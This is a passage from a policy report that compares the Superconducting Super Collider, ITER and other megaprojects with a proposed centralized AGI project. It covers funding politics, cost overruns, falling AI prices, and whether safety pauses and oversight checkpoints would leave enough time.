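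Some subcontractors had working systems. GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993) reported that the subcontractor responsible for tunnels and buildings was 19% behind schedule and 51% over budget. The department objected that early trends could mislead. It also required the auditors to interview project staff with department reviewers present, which probably did not reassure Congress.

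Energy secretary James Watkins tried to take control from the physicists. In late 1990 he had Edward Siskin installed as the laboratory's general manager, and engineers from the shrinking defence industry came to dominate construction. They clashed with the physicists over how to run a large project. Thomas Kirk, who helped close the laboratory, later said that its three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another and that the manager of the magnet designers had no experience with magnets (reported by Raddick for the American Physical Society).

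Watkins was probably right that the physicists needed help. After John Rees, an accelerator physicist, became project manager in 1992, he and Siskin worked well together and got the tracking system running. But Riordan thinks the engineers' influence put off senior physicists who might otherwise have moved to Texas, and by then the project had a reputation in Congress for being out of control.

### The money that never came from abroad

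The United States at first intended to build and pay for the collider alone (Physics Today, 1994). As the price rose, members of Congress demanded foreign contributions, and by 1991 the Department of Energy was counting on $1.7 billion from other countries, including about $1.36 billion it hoped to get from Japan.

By September 1992 the Department of Energy had about $15 million in foreign contributions, and even that figure was generous. GAO's *Foreign Contributions to the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) explains that the department was paying Russian and Chinese laboratories up to half the American price for components and counting the discount as a contribution. South Korea offered scientists and technicians, but its companies wanted a chance to bid for magnet contracts. The department refused, and the talks stalled.

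Japanese officials told GAO that they would contribute only if both the administration and Congress strongly supported the project. But many members of Congress wanted to see Japanese money before supporting it.

A presidential request might have broken this deadlock. In early 1993 energy secretary Hazel O'Leary circulated a draft letter in which Clinton would ask Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. Clinton never sent it. Documents released in 2014 show that the National Security Council objected strongly, because the Japanese might conclude that Washington cared more about the collider than about aid to Russia. Riordan thinks a Japanese contribution might have saved the project. That's plausible, but the House had already voted once to end it, so Japan had the doubts about American support that its officials had described to GAO.

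### What changed the House's mind

The 1989 vote below comes from Riordan, and most of the others come from the historian Daniel Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC*. The Senate's August 1992 vote comes from Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*, and the last vote comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*.

| Date | Chamber | Vote | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
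| 1989 | House | 331–92 | Start construction |
| June 1992 | House | 232–181 | End the project |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62–32 | Keep it |
| June 1993 | House | 280–150 | End it |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57–42 | Keep it |
| 19 October 1993 | House | 282–143 | End it |
| 27 October 1993 | Senate | 89–11 | Pass the bill that closed it |

For more than a year the Senate kept the project from being cancelled, largely thanks to J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired both committees that dealt with it. He had opposed the collider until General Dynamics promised to make magnets at a factory in his state.

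Any explanation of the cancellation has to account for the change in House support between 1989 and 1992. The Texas site, the machine's energy and American control stayed the same over that period, so they can't be the whole explanation. Neither can disappointment among the losing states, because the House backed the project by a huge majority after the department had chosen Texas.

The collider's cost rose, but Kirk doubts that this killed the project, because other big physics projects have doubled in cost and survived. David Goldston, who worked for the collider's leading opponent in the House, Sherwood Boehlert, said the increases mattered because they made the project look out of control when Congress was trying to save money. A 1990 budget law had limited growth in most domestic spending to inflation, so more money for the collider meant less for other programs.

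Johnston blamed the collider's defeat on the 113 new members whom voters sent to the House in 1992 with instructions to cut spending. They did vote almost three to one against it in October 1993. But returning members also voted against it, by 200 to 111, so it would have lost without the newcomers.

The spending limits also turned other physicists into opponents. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solid materials, told Congress that particle physicists already received about ten times as much funding per head as people in other fields. Claims about practical benefits especially annoyed him and others. A deputy energy secretary had told a congressional committee that work on the collider's magnets made magnetic resonance imaging possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, another laureate, replied that such scanners would be "alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed".

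Kevles thinks the end of the Cold War mattered most. Politicians had paid for particle physics since 1945 partly because nuclear physics had produced the bomb, and they didn't want the Soviet Union to make the next such discovery first. By 1993 that reason was gone. Republican senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the collider if the country had still been competing with a superpower like the Soviet Union. Local interests couldn't replace that support, because most of the procurement money went to five states.

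Riordan used to stress the Cold War too, but now argues that the project was simply too large for one country. Panofsky had suggested privately that it was "a bridge too far" for American particle physics. The International Space Station is a problem for Riordan's view, because it cost far more and was also led by Americans. AIP's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that in the same week of June 1993, the House voted 280 to 150 to end the collider and spared the station by a single vote. But the station already had committed foreign partners, which supports Riordan's view that the collider should have been international from the start. Still, Kevles explains the timing better. The United States could have afforded the collider, but most of Congress no longer had a strong reason to want it.

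### Why the Large Hadron Collider survived

CERN's Large Hadron Collider also had serious trouble, but it was not cancelled. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009, and the full price, including labour and members' components, approached $10 billion. In September 2008 dozens of its magnets suddenly lost their superconductivity.

*Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, gives several reasons why CERN's Large Hadron Collider survived and the Super Collider did not. CERN reused a 27-kilometre tunnel from an earlier machine, and its staff had built accelerators together for decades. One physicist, Lyn Evans, managed the project throughout. When a large overrun appeared in 2001, CERN's Council dealt with it, and no parliament could summon Evans to testify or threaten to end the project in each year's budget. Science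 ministries sat on the Council, so scientists in other fields could raise their concerns before approval, whereas American critics had to complain in public afterwards.

CERN also obtained commitments from Canada, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States before its Council approved the full design of the Large Hadron Collider in 1996. The Department of Energy started building the Super Collider before it looked for funding partners.

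CERN was also lucky. The Super Collider's cancellation left it with no rival for foreign money, and the Higgs boson turned out to be light, at 0.125 TeV, so the Large Hadron Collider could find it while running at about half its planned 14 TeV. Nobody knew in 1983 that the Higgs would be so light, which weakens Riordan's claim that a smaller American machine would have been the wiser choice.

The Americans could have followed CERN's example by building at Fermilab. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building on a new site in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost, though the department's figures were between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. But they doubt that any government could have given one state a project worth more than $5 billion, with over 2,000 skilled jobs, without a competition. An upgrade costing less than $1 billion might have gone straight to Fermilab.

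### After the cancellation

About 15 miles of tunnel were finished when funding ended. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) estimated that about 15,000 jobs were affected. Congress redirected the $640 million meant for that year's construction to the shutdown. By March 1994 the Department of Energy expected closing to cost $568 million, not counting the $539 million that Texas wanted back (GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994)).

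Physicists took the cancellation badly. Hundreds of young researchers were already applying for single university posts, and some theorists left for Wall Street. But Kevles points out that the job shortage began around 1990 with defence cuts and a recession, and that Congress funded several new particle physics projects in the same year that it ended the collider. The lasting loss was leadership in particle physics, which moved to CERN. Americans continued their research there, as Webre had suggested in 1988. He estimated then that joining the European machine would cost the United States $0.6–1 billion.

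Being able to cancel the Super Collider was a strength in some ways. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (1992) predicted that the more Congress invested, the more likely it was to continue, even if costs rose and foreign money never arrived. But ten weeks later the House voted to end the project. Congress escaped commitment lock-in, as ITER's members never have, and saved taxpayers a further $9 billion or so.

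But Congress used this power badly. It gave the collider $182 million less than the department requested for 1992 and 1993, which raised the final cost, and each vote to end the project gave Japan another reason to wait. In 1992, GAO had suggested a better approach, which was to fund the collider only if the department had a working control system and firm foreign commitments by a fixed date. With such conditions, Congress could have stopped earlier and more cheaply, or committed properly to the project.

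### What annual budgets would do to an AGI project

The historians and auditors of the collider weren't writing about AI, so applying this history to AGI is an inference. An AGI project would pass Kevles's test more easily than the collider did, because it would have obvious military and economic uses and politicians could present it as a way to beat China. That last reason could disappear too. If the United States and China reached the kind of agreement that Katzke and Futerman want, Congress might lose interest in the project just as its managers gained time to be careful.

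Annual budgeting would be a bigger problem for an AGI project than it was for the collider. The collider's tunnel would have lasted for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. At the price Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, replacing a leading computing cluster every four years would take more than $5 billion a year, not counting electricity or staff. That is about eight times what Clinton requested for the collider in 1994. When Congress cut the collider's budget for a year, physicists waited longer for the same machine, but an AGI project might never regain its lead after such a cut.

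However, an AGI project would be easier to defend politically and cheaper to abandon. It could show politicians a better model every year, whereas the collider would have produced no results for a decade. If it were cancelled, its chips and data centres could be sold to other buyers, unlike the 15 miles of tunnel dug for the collider. It could also sell its services, as AI companies already do, and so rely less on Congress. That would make a hasty cancellation less likely, but it would also weaken one of the few outside checks on a project with a monopoly.

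Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, with a Republican still in the White House. The collider's history doesn't suggest that a change of party would by itself end a project. Democrats controlled both houses in 1989, when the House approved the collider, and in 1993, when Congress ended it. Members of both parties voted on each side.

ITER's loss of most of its American funding in late 2007 is a closer parallel. Committees in both houses had approved the full American contribution of $160 million for 2008. Then the Democratic leaders of Congress had to cut spending bills to meet President Bush's limits, and they looked for priorities of his to cut in return. ITER received $10 million, and even that was an oversight. Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) found no congressional objection to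 ITER itself. Any AGI project that voters associate with one president could suffer in the same way. The Genesis Mission is an obvious candidate because President Trump created it and it needs money from Congress.

### Would allies trust Washington?

American unreliability would matter even more to allies, who would be putting their own money into the project. Robert Aymar, who had led ITER and then CERN, told Physics Today that one Congress cannot instruct the next to pay for anything. Under MacAskill's plan, members might not agree on permanent terms until 2045, so a project that started in 2027 could face nine Congresses before then.

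Annual budgets don't fully explain the problem. Albrecht Wagner, who ran Germany's main accelerator laboratory, pointed out that Germany also budgets every year or two, but its parliamentary committees consult the affected agencies before cutting. Britain has also abandoned an international physics project. The United States has often been a good partner. It kept its promises to the Large Hadron Collider, and most of the people Physics Today interviewed praised its record on projects costing tens of millions of dollars or less, but an AGI project would cost about a thousand times as much.

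Money paid in advance would help if political support faded. In January 1993 Watkins asked Congress to provide the collider's entire remaining federal cost, $5.5 billion, in a single year. Congress didn't agree, and GAO warned that even full funding would not keep the project on budget. MacAskill's members would buy shares, so a government that lost interest couldn't easily take back what it had already paid. But a single purchase would not cover new chips every few years, and the United States would own most of the shares. If Congress refused to buy more, the other founders would struggle to replace its money.

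Brundage's idea that commitments should take effect only once enough others have signed is the best answer to the deadlock between Congress and Japan. Japan could have promised $1 billion on condition that Congress approved its own share, and Congress could have voted knowing that Japan would then contribute, so neither would have had to move first.

The Reagan administration promoted the collider as a way to restore American leadership, and other countries were unenthusiastic about paying to be junior partners. America's allies would also be junior partners in MacAskill's design, though the profits and access to the AI would give them more reason to join than the collider offered. But an American president who promised voters that the project would keep their country ahead would repeat Reagan's mistake.

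### A new organization or an existing one?

Like ITER, the collider is evidence for giving the work to people who already know how to do it. The collider's managers had to recruit staff, write procedures and build a laboratory while defending a huge budget, and many of the physicists who had designed the machine went back to their old jobs. MacAskill's plan to hire an existing AI company would avoid most of these problems. The proposals by Petropoulos and colleagues and by Abecassis and colleagues would require a new institution, though existing universities and companies could do part of its work.

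A single AGI project would face political pressures like those on the collider in Texas. Governments that pay tens of billions of dollars will want an open competition and a share of the jobs, and companies that lose the contract will have allies in Congress. The project could win votes by spreading its data centres across many states. Starting smaller would also help. The Department of Energy could probably have given Fermilab a modest upgrade without a national contest, and a government could begin with one shared safety laboratory inside an existing organization and expand it only if the work went well.

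## How well four troubled projects predict an AGI project

ITER, the Human Brain Project, the Fifth Generation project and the Super Collider are well known partly because they went wrong. Anyone who picks cases for that reason will find four troubled projects, whether most large public projects fail or hardly any do. We can learn a lot from such cases about how projects fail, but not how often they do.

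Claims about causes have the same weakness. ITER's members share control and the reactor is very late, but the Human Genome Project weakens this as evidence against sharing control, since laboratories in six countries divided that work and finished early. Estimating how likely an AGI project is to disappoint requires a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to predict the new one, and that set has to include the successes.

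### The megaproject record

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has the best-known collection of project data. It covers more than 16,000 projects in over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*. Flyvbjerg told Thought Economics that only 8.5% of projects met or beat both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners promised. He calls this pattern the "iron law" of megaprojects.

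Finishing on time seems to be harder than staying on budget. In the sample of 3,022 projects in Saïd Business School's *How large are megaprojects*, 27% met their budget but only 2.8% were also on time, so about nine in ten of those within budget still finished late.

Flyvbjerg has also made the point with simple arithmetic, which Hosseini and Farid (2025) repeat in *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects*. If one project in ten meets its budget, one in ten its deadline and one in ten its promised benefits, and the three are independent, about one in a thousand meets all three. They probably aren't independent, because a late project has to keep paying its staff, so full success should be somewhat more common.

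The overall figures are a poor guide to any particular project, because overruns differ so much between types of project. Most of the numbers below come from *How Big Things Get Done*, the 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner. Its averages for nuclear power appear in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The data-centre figures are from slides by Atif Ansar (2023), an Oxford researcher whose company sells project-management software. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) provides the older IT sample.

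| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Average delay | Extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 65% | One in five above 202% (including nuclear waste stores) |
| Major buildings | 62% | Not given | Scottish Parliament, 1,600% |
| IT, 1,471 projects | 27% | Not given | One in six averaged 200% |
| IT, later data | Not given | Not given | 18% averaged 447% |
| Data centres | 6% | 34% | None |

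The average cost overrun for IT is misleading because most projects went fine and a few were disasters. If one project in six overran by 200%, those projects alone added 33 points to the average, so the other five in six must have finished about 8% under budget on average. In the later data, the disasters alone would add about 80 points. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the highest cost risk, mainly because of these extreme overruns.

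The worst overruns include the Suez Canal, which cost 1,900% more than planned, and the Scottish Parliament building, which cost 1,600% more, according to Social Science Space's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (2023).

### How far to trust the figures

Flyvbjerg's samples aren't random either. For a study of IT projects in *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) approached 365 organisations and got usable data from 34. They warn that organisations willing to share good records are probably better managed than most, so IT projects in general may perform worse than those in the sample.

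The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Flyvbjerg's database puts the James Webb Space Telescope 450% over budget, but the overrun is roughly twice that when measured against the telescope's earliest price of a little over $1 billion. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, a project with a large overrun is also almost never exactly the one that planners first costed, so a government may have paid more because it got something better. That is a reasonable excuse for some buildings but a weak one for the Super Collider, because its physicists widened the magnets to reach the collision rate they had already promised.

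A bigger problem with using these projects to predict an AGI project is that most of them were not research. The planners of a road can forecast how many cars will use it and later count them. A research project may finish on time and on budget and find nothing, or finish late and find something nobody expected.

### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulty could be useful. In the 1960s he studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank. One, a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, relied on nearby bamboo forests. Soon after it opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began testing faster-growing plants, and the mill ended up with more varied supplies. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might never have built the mill.

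Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand. People underestimate how hard a project will be, but they also underestimate how inventive they will become once in trouble, so the two mistakes can cancel out. *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes him as writing that people stuck with a project attack its unsuspected difficulties "and sometimes even succeed".

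Flyvbjerg (2016), in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, replied that ignorance mostly leads people to start projects they should have avoided, and that Hirschman had drawn broad conclusions from too small a sample. The four projects here are an even smaller sample. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg later agreed with his critics that the Hiding Hand exists, and found that unexpected benefits outweighed unexpected costs in about a fifth of projects.

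A one-in-five success rate is not negligible, since a funder that backs a hundred overoptimistic projects might do well if the twenty that succeed are valuable enough. But this is a poor defence of a single AGI project, because a government that puts everything into one project has only one chance to succeed.

Hirschman's mechanism also requires people to be stuck with a project. ITER's members are, and its engineers eventually worked out how to repair the bent vessel sectors and cracked pipes. The Super Collider's managers never got the chance to solve their problems, because Congress could cancel the project. Of the four, the brain project perhaps came closest to a happy accident when it moved from simulating a brain to building shared research tools.

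For AGI, much depends on which difficulty planners underestimate. If training needs more chips than they expected, they can buy more or find a method that needs fewer, just as the paper mill's managers could survive their mistake and look for more bamboo. If controlling the system is harder than they expected, they may find out too late to devise a solution.

### Three projects that met their goals

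The usual counterexamples are the Manhattan Project, the Apollo moon landings and the Human Genome Project. They are as biased a sample as the four failures, because people remember them for their success.

When the US Army took over the atomic bomb programme in 1942, physicists knew that uranium atoms could split but had not yet produced a sustained chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first one that December. General Leslie Groves ran the whole project, and scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945. By Flyvbjerg's standards the project still failed on cost. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 listed about $500 million in costs, and the total came to about $2 billion. The rivalry with Germany had justified the hurry, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test.

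Apollo did much better on cost. When President Kennedy asked Congress for a moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one man into space, for 15 minutes. NASA's administrator, James Webb, roughly doubled his engineers' estimate before giving Congress a figure of about $20 billion. The programme cost about $25 billion, and astronauts landed in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline. Without Webb's increase, Apollo would probably be a standard example of a cost overrun. Political support faded almost as soon as the landing succeeded, and NASA cancelled the last three planned missions.

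The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of $3 billion and a 15-year schedule. It finished in 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. It had no single boss. The National Institutes of Health led the largest part, and the US Department of Energy and Britain's Wellcome Trust paid for much of the rest. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would read the genome in three years, and within months the public project had brought its own deadline forward. The planners had also chosen a goal they could reach, leaving out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. Other scientists completed the genome in 2022.

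The entries below are rough judgements about how each project stood for most of its life.

| Project | Proven principle | Clear finish line | One accountable manager | Urgency | Secure funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until the landing |
| Human Genome Project | Yes | Yes | No | From 1998 | Yes |
| ITER | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Mostly |
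| Human Brain Project | No | No | No | No | About half |
| Fifth Generation | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Super Collider | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Urgency is the only feature that all three successes had, at least for a time, and all four troubled projects lacked. But urgency can't be enough by itself, because not every wartime weapons programme succeeds. With five features and only seven projects, it would be surprising if no feature separated the successes from the troubled projects.

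The comparison between ITER and the Human Genome Project is more useful, because neither had one accountable manager and only ITER suffered badly for it. Laboratories could read separate stretches of the genome, and if one was slow, another could take over its stretch while the rest carried on. ITER's parts have to fit together to within millimetres, so a late or faulty part can stop everyone's work. Sharing control seems to do much less harm when the work can be divided into independent parts.

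An AGI project would have plenty of urgency, but it would be much harder to tell when it had succeeded than it was for the three successes. It is obvious whether a bomb has exploded, but experts could argue for years about whether a system does "essentially all" useful work, especially if the managers get a bonus, or a treaty expires, when it does. The Genome Project suggests a partial answer, which is to write down in advance a target that outsiders can check, and to admit what it leaves out. Some of the work, such as safety testing and gathering training data, divides up easily, but a single training run is more like ITER, because a fault in one part can spoil the whole.

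### What a CERN for AI might cost

Advocates might reply that AGI is too different from anything in Flyvbjerg's database for his figures to apply. In the 2024 study, he and his colleagues asked the managers of 219 IT projects to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun, but they found no link with delays.

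They conclude that believing a project is unique stops its managers from learning from other projects. The correlation doesn't prove this, because some of the projects may really have been unusual and therefore harder. But figures from other projects can be useful even when the new one is unusual. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025) describes a Swedish official who had to estimate the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations, which hardly anyone had done. He took the overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum and assumed that the nuclear work would overrun by more.

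The same method works for the European "CERN for AI", which has a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Nuclear plants serve here as a proxy for first-of-a-kind plants because good data exist on them and builders often treat each one as a new design, though few are literally the first of their kind.

| Reference class | Cost at the average overrun | Cost in a bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | €32–37 billion | No extreme cases in the sample |
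| IT, 1,471 projects | €38–44 billion | €90–105 billion (one in six) |
| IT, later data | About €54–63 billion, if the other projects met their budgets | €164–191 billion (18% of projects) |
| Nuclear power | €66–77 billion | Above €91–106 billion (one in five) |

The highest figure in the table is six times the lowest, although the project and its budget are the same in every row. A supporter could choose data centres and a critic could choose IT, and both would be using real data.

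Splitting the budget narrows the range a little. About €25 billion is for data centres. If the data centres overran by 6% and the remaining €5–10 billion by the 27% of the older IT sample, the total would be €33–39 billion. If the remainder instead overran as badly as one of the later IT disasters, the total would be €54–81 billion. The worst outcome is less likely than this suggests, because much of the remainder would pay for researchers, and a government can cap a research budget. But a capped budget doesn't guarantee results. The Human Brain Project spent about half its planned budget and missed its main goal.

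The 6% is almost certainly too low for this project. The data centres in Ansar's sample took 1.3 years on average, and he collected the figures before the current boom. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre cost trends* (2025) says that extensive global cost figures for AI data centres don't exist yet. Iacobacci's *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* reports that construction costs in the busiest American markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average. *The Data Center Delivery Problem*, by the forecasting company nPlan, reports that a $1 billion data centre routinely ends up costing $1.3 billion. The same overrun would bring the European budget to €39–46 billion. nPlan sells help with this problem, so its figure may be too high.

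The budget is also an early estimate by a think tank. Flyvbjerg's IT study measures overruns from the final decision to invest, by which time a project's estimated cost has often already risen. The Super Collider's estimate rose by more than half in its first four years. So €32 billion is best treated as a minimum, and around €40–60 billion seems a more sensible figure for governments to plan on. The top of that range is a judgement, since no sample of comparable AI projects exists.

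The delay is easier to estimate. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, Ansar says that nine in ten data centres are late. A three-year programme would take four years at the average delay of 34%, and almost five at the nuclear average of 65%.

### Methods that already work

The best reason to prefer the milder reference classes is that AI companies' methods already work at scale, unlike those the Human Brain Project and the Fifth Generation project started with. Building the next model is therefore more like building another data centre than building the first fusion reactor of its size.

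That reason doesn't extend to safety, and it would be a mistake to average the outlook for models and safety. A project could build its models on time and on budget while its safety work was years behind, and the people doing that work would then be under pressure from the schedule.

### Rivals with money

ITER had no commercial competitors when its members signed the agreement, and the Super Collider's only rival was another public laboratory. An AGI project would start behind several rich companies. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) reports that five American technology companies increased their capital spending from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Analysts expect more than $800 billion in 2026, and the European project's three-year budget is about a twentieth of that.

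Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). At that rate it spends about as much in a year as the European project would in three. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, so the European project's €25 billion for data centres would not buy one. The budget may therefore be too small even if the project keeps to it.

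Customers pay for much of this, which wasn't true of any of the four projects. In May 2026 Anthropic was earning roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending in 2026 to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, so they increasingly rely on lenders and outside investors, who can change their minds as Congress did.

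Private projects also run late. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion data centre programme. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) reports that by the middle of that year they were aiming to finish one small data centre by December. OpenAI and its partners later halted plans for sites in Britain and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

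Ansar and his co-authors also compared the data-centre capacity expected in several regions with the capacity delivered. The share delivered ranged from 38% in Asia and the Pacific to 70% in Europe. These are loose comparisons, because the expected and delivered figures often come from different sources and periods. The Oxford Smith School's summary of the work, *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), is more dramatic. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres by satellite, thinks a popular claim that half of American projects for 2026 are in trouble rests on a bad count. It finds that the two largest builders alone have more capacity under construction than the five gigawatts counted for the whole country.

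Even if SemiAnalysis is right, the companies build fast but are often late, and it is fairer to hold a public project to that record than to perfect punctuality. A public project might do better at getting connected to the power grid. Ansar and his co-authors consider grid connections perhaps the worst bottleneck, and American power projects have waited more than four years on average for one. Governments control permits and can influence who gets connected first, though any project a government favoured would have this advantage, including a private one.

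### How quickly a target gets cheaper

A late AGI project would also lose the value of what it was building. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching chosen scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a hard science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the tests, the price of a given performance fell about 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

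Suppose an AGI project plans to reach some level of performance on a certain date and arrives two years late. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, a rival could reach the original target by then for 1/(13 × 13), or 1/169, of the price. Work that would have cost €1,000 on the planned date would cost about €6. A three-year programme would also finish two years late if it overran by the same proportion as the average nuclear project.

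The calculation assumes that prices fall at a steady rate, but Roodman and Bye found that the fall slowed. Prices fell about 75-fold a year just after a level of performance first appeared, and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declined smoothly, prices would fall about 350-fold over the two years, so 169-fold may be too low for a project at the frontier.

There are more serious reasons for caution. Roodman and Bye measured the price of running a model, while a project's largest early cost is developing one. Epoch AI estimates in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that development costs fall about threefold a year. Tests are also an imperfect guide to useful work. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling,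 however, because newer models use many more words of reasoning. Zhu's result also depends on the choice of tests. Leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly fall by 0.49 on a logarithmic scale, against a total of 0.73.

| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Price after a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model at a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 1/169 |
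| The same, in an earlier estimate (Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*) | 5–10-fold | 1/25 to 1/100 |
| Developing a model of given ability (Epoch AI) | About 3-fold | 1/9 |
| Running a model, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | About 2-fold | Just under 1/4 |
| Completing a task (Zhu) | None | Full price |

The development figure is the one that matters for a rival that has to train its own model, and a discount of eight-ninths is still large. But many rivals wouldn't have to train anything. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continues, a project that reached its original target two years late might be offering something people could already run at home.

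The managers would raise the original target, as AI companies do with every new model, and ask governments to approve a new budget. ITER's members have changed their plan three times in 18 years. An AGI project might need to change its plan every year, which would make it hard for auditors to judge whether the project was late.

Better methods could also undermine MacAskill's limit on training runs within a couple of years. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took the full limit to train when members signed the treaty could be matched two years later with about a tenth of that computing. Lowering the limit every year would leave inspectors with far more computers to check.

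## Whether delay would be a cost or a safeguard

Auditors and historians treated the delays at ITER and the Super Collider as failures because the sponsors wanted results soon. Some advocates of a single AGI project want it to be able to go slowly, so they wouldn't necessarily consider a late project a failure. But they want managers to be able to choose to pause at a dangerous moment, whereas nobody chose most of the delays in the four projects.

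### Why advocates want to be able to stop

MacAskill wants the project to hurry early on so that it can slow down later. In Forethought's design, it would train much larger models than companies would otherwise attempt, and he expects this to bring AGI sooner. He would "gladly trade" that for developers having more control and being able to stop and start. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, think the crucial time to slow down is between human-level and superintelligent AI.

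Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects more delay than that. The report is about how to make such a project less dangerous. It assumes the US government has already taken over AGI development and takes no position on whether the government should have.

Under its rules, engineers would have to stop at several checkpoints while developing each model:

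1. before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
2. before post-training, which refines the model;
3. before the project's own staff start using it;
4. before anyone gives it access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the project's developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would have to approve the safety case by a supermajority.

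Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that obeyed the rules would therefore have to wait for scientific breakthroughs, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants its leaders to accept and prepare for that. How long they would wait depends almost entirely on how fast safety research advances.

A monopoly would make safety rules easier to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one standard without worrying about domestic rivals.

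Other supporters of a national project mainly want it to be fast. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for strong oversight but also describes an "imperative for speed", on the grounds that the race with China is already under way. A government could build the organisation Hastings-Woodhouse describes and then appoint people who put speed first.

### How much time there would be

The time available for safety work depends on who else is allowed to build frontier AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation could provide about ten years. The US government acting without such cooperation might secure one to three years, and a leading company might have only two to nine months.

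If every capable country accepted a ban on outside development, a slow project would give everyone more time. If China did not accept the ban, the project could pause only for as long as its lead lasted. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping China from evading chip export controls and from training its models on the output of American ones.

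An ordinary delay could use up that lead. A three-year programme would finish about a year late if it had the average delay for data centres, and about two years late if it had the average for nuclear plants. The managers might then reach the most dangerous stage with no time left to pause. The comparison is rough, because China's developers could also be late and the project might hire a company that was already ahead. Even so, people who want AI to slow down still need the project to be competent.

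If governments don't ban outside development at all, companies will overtake a slow project, as private fusion companies may overtake ITER. The project then wouldn't slow anyone down, and its safety researchers would be studying weaker models than those the public was using. The two European designs run this risk. They could still produce useful safety research, but companies wouldn't have to wait for it.

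Even with a complete ban, some delays would be worth much more than others. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would not require a single project, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries" to scale up slowly.

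One co-author gives personal estimates of the chance of a "great future" in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*:

| What governments do | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Carry out the ten-year plan well | 95% |
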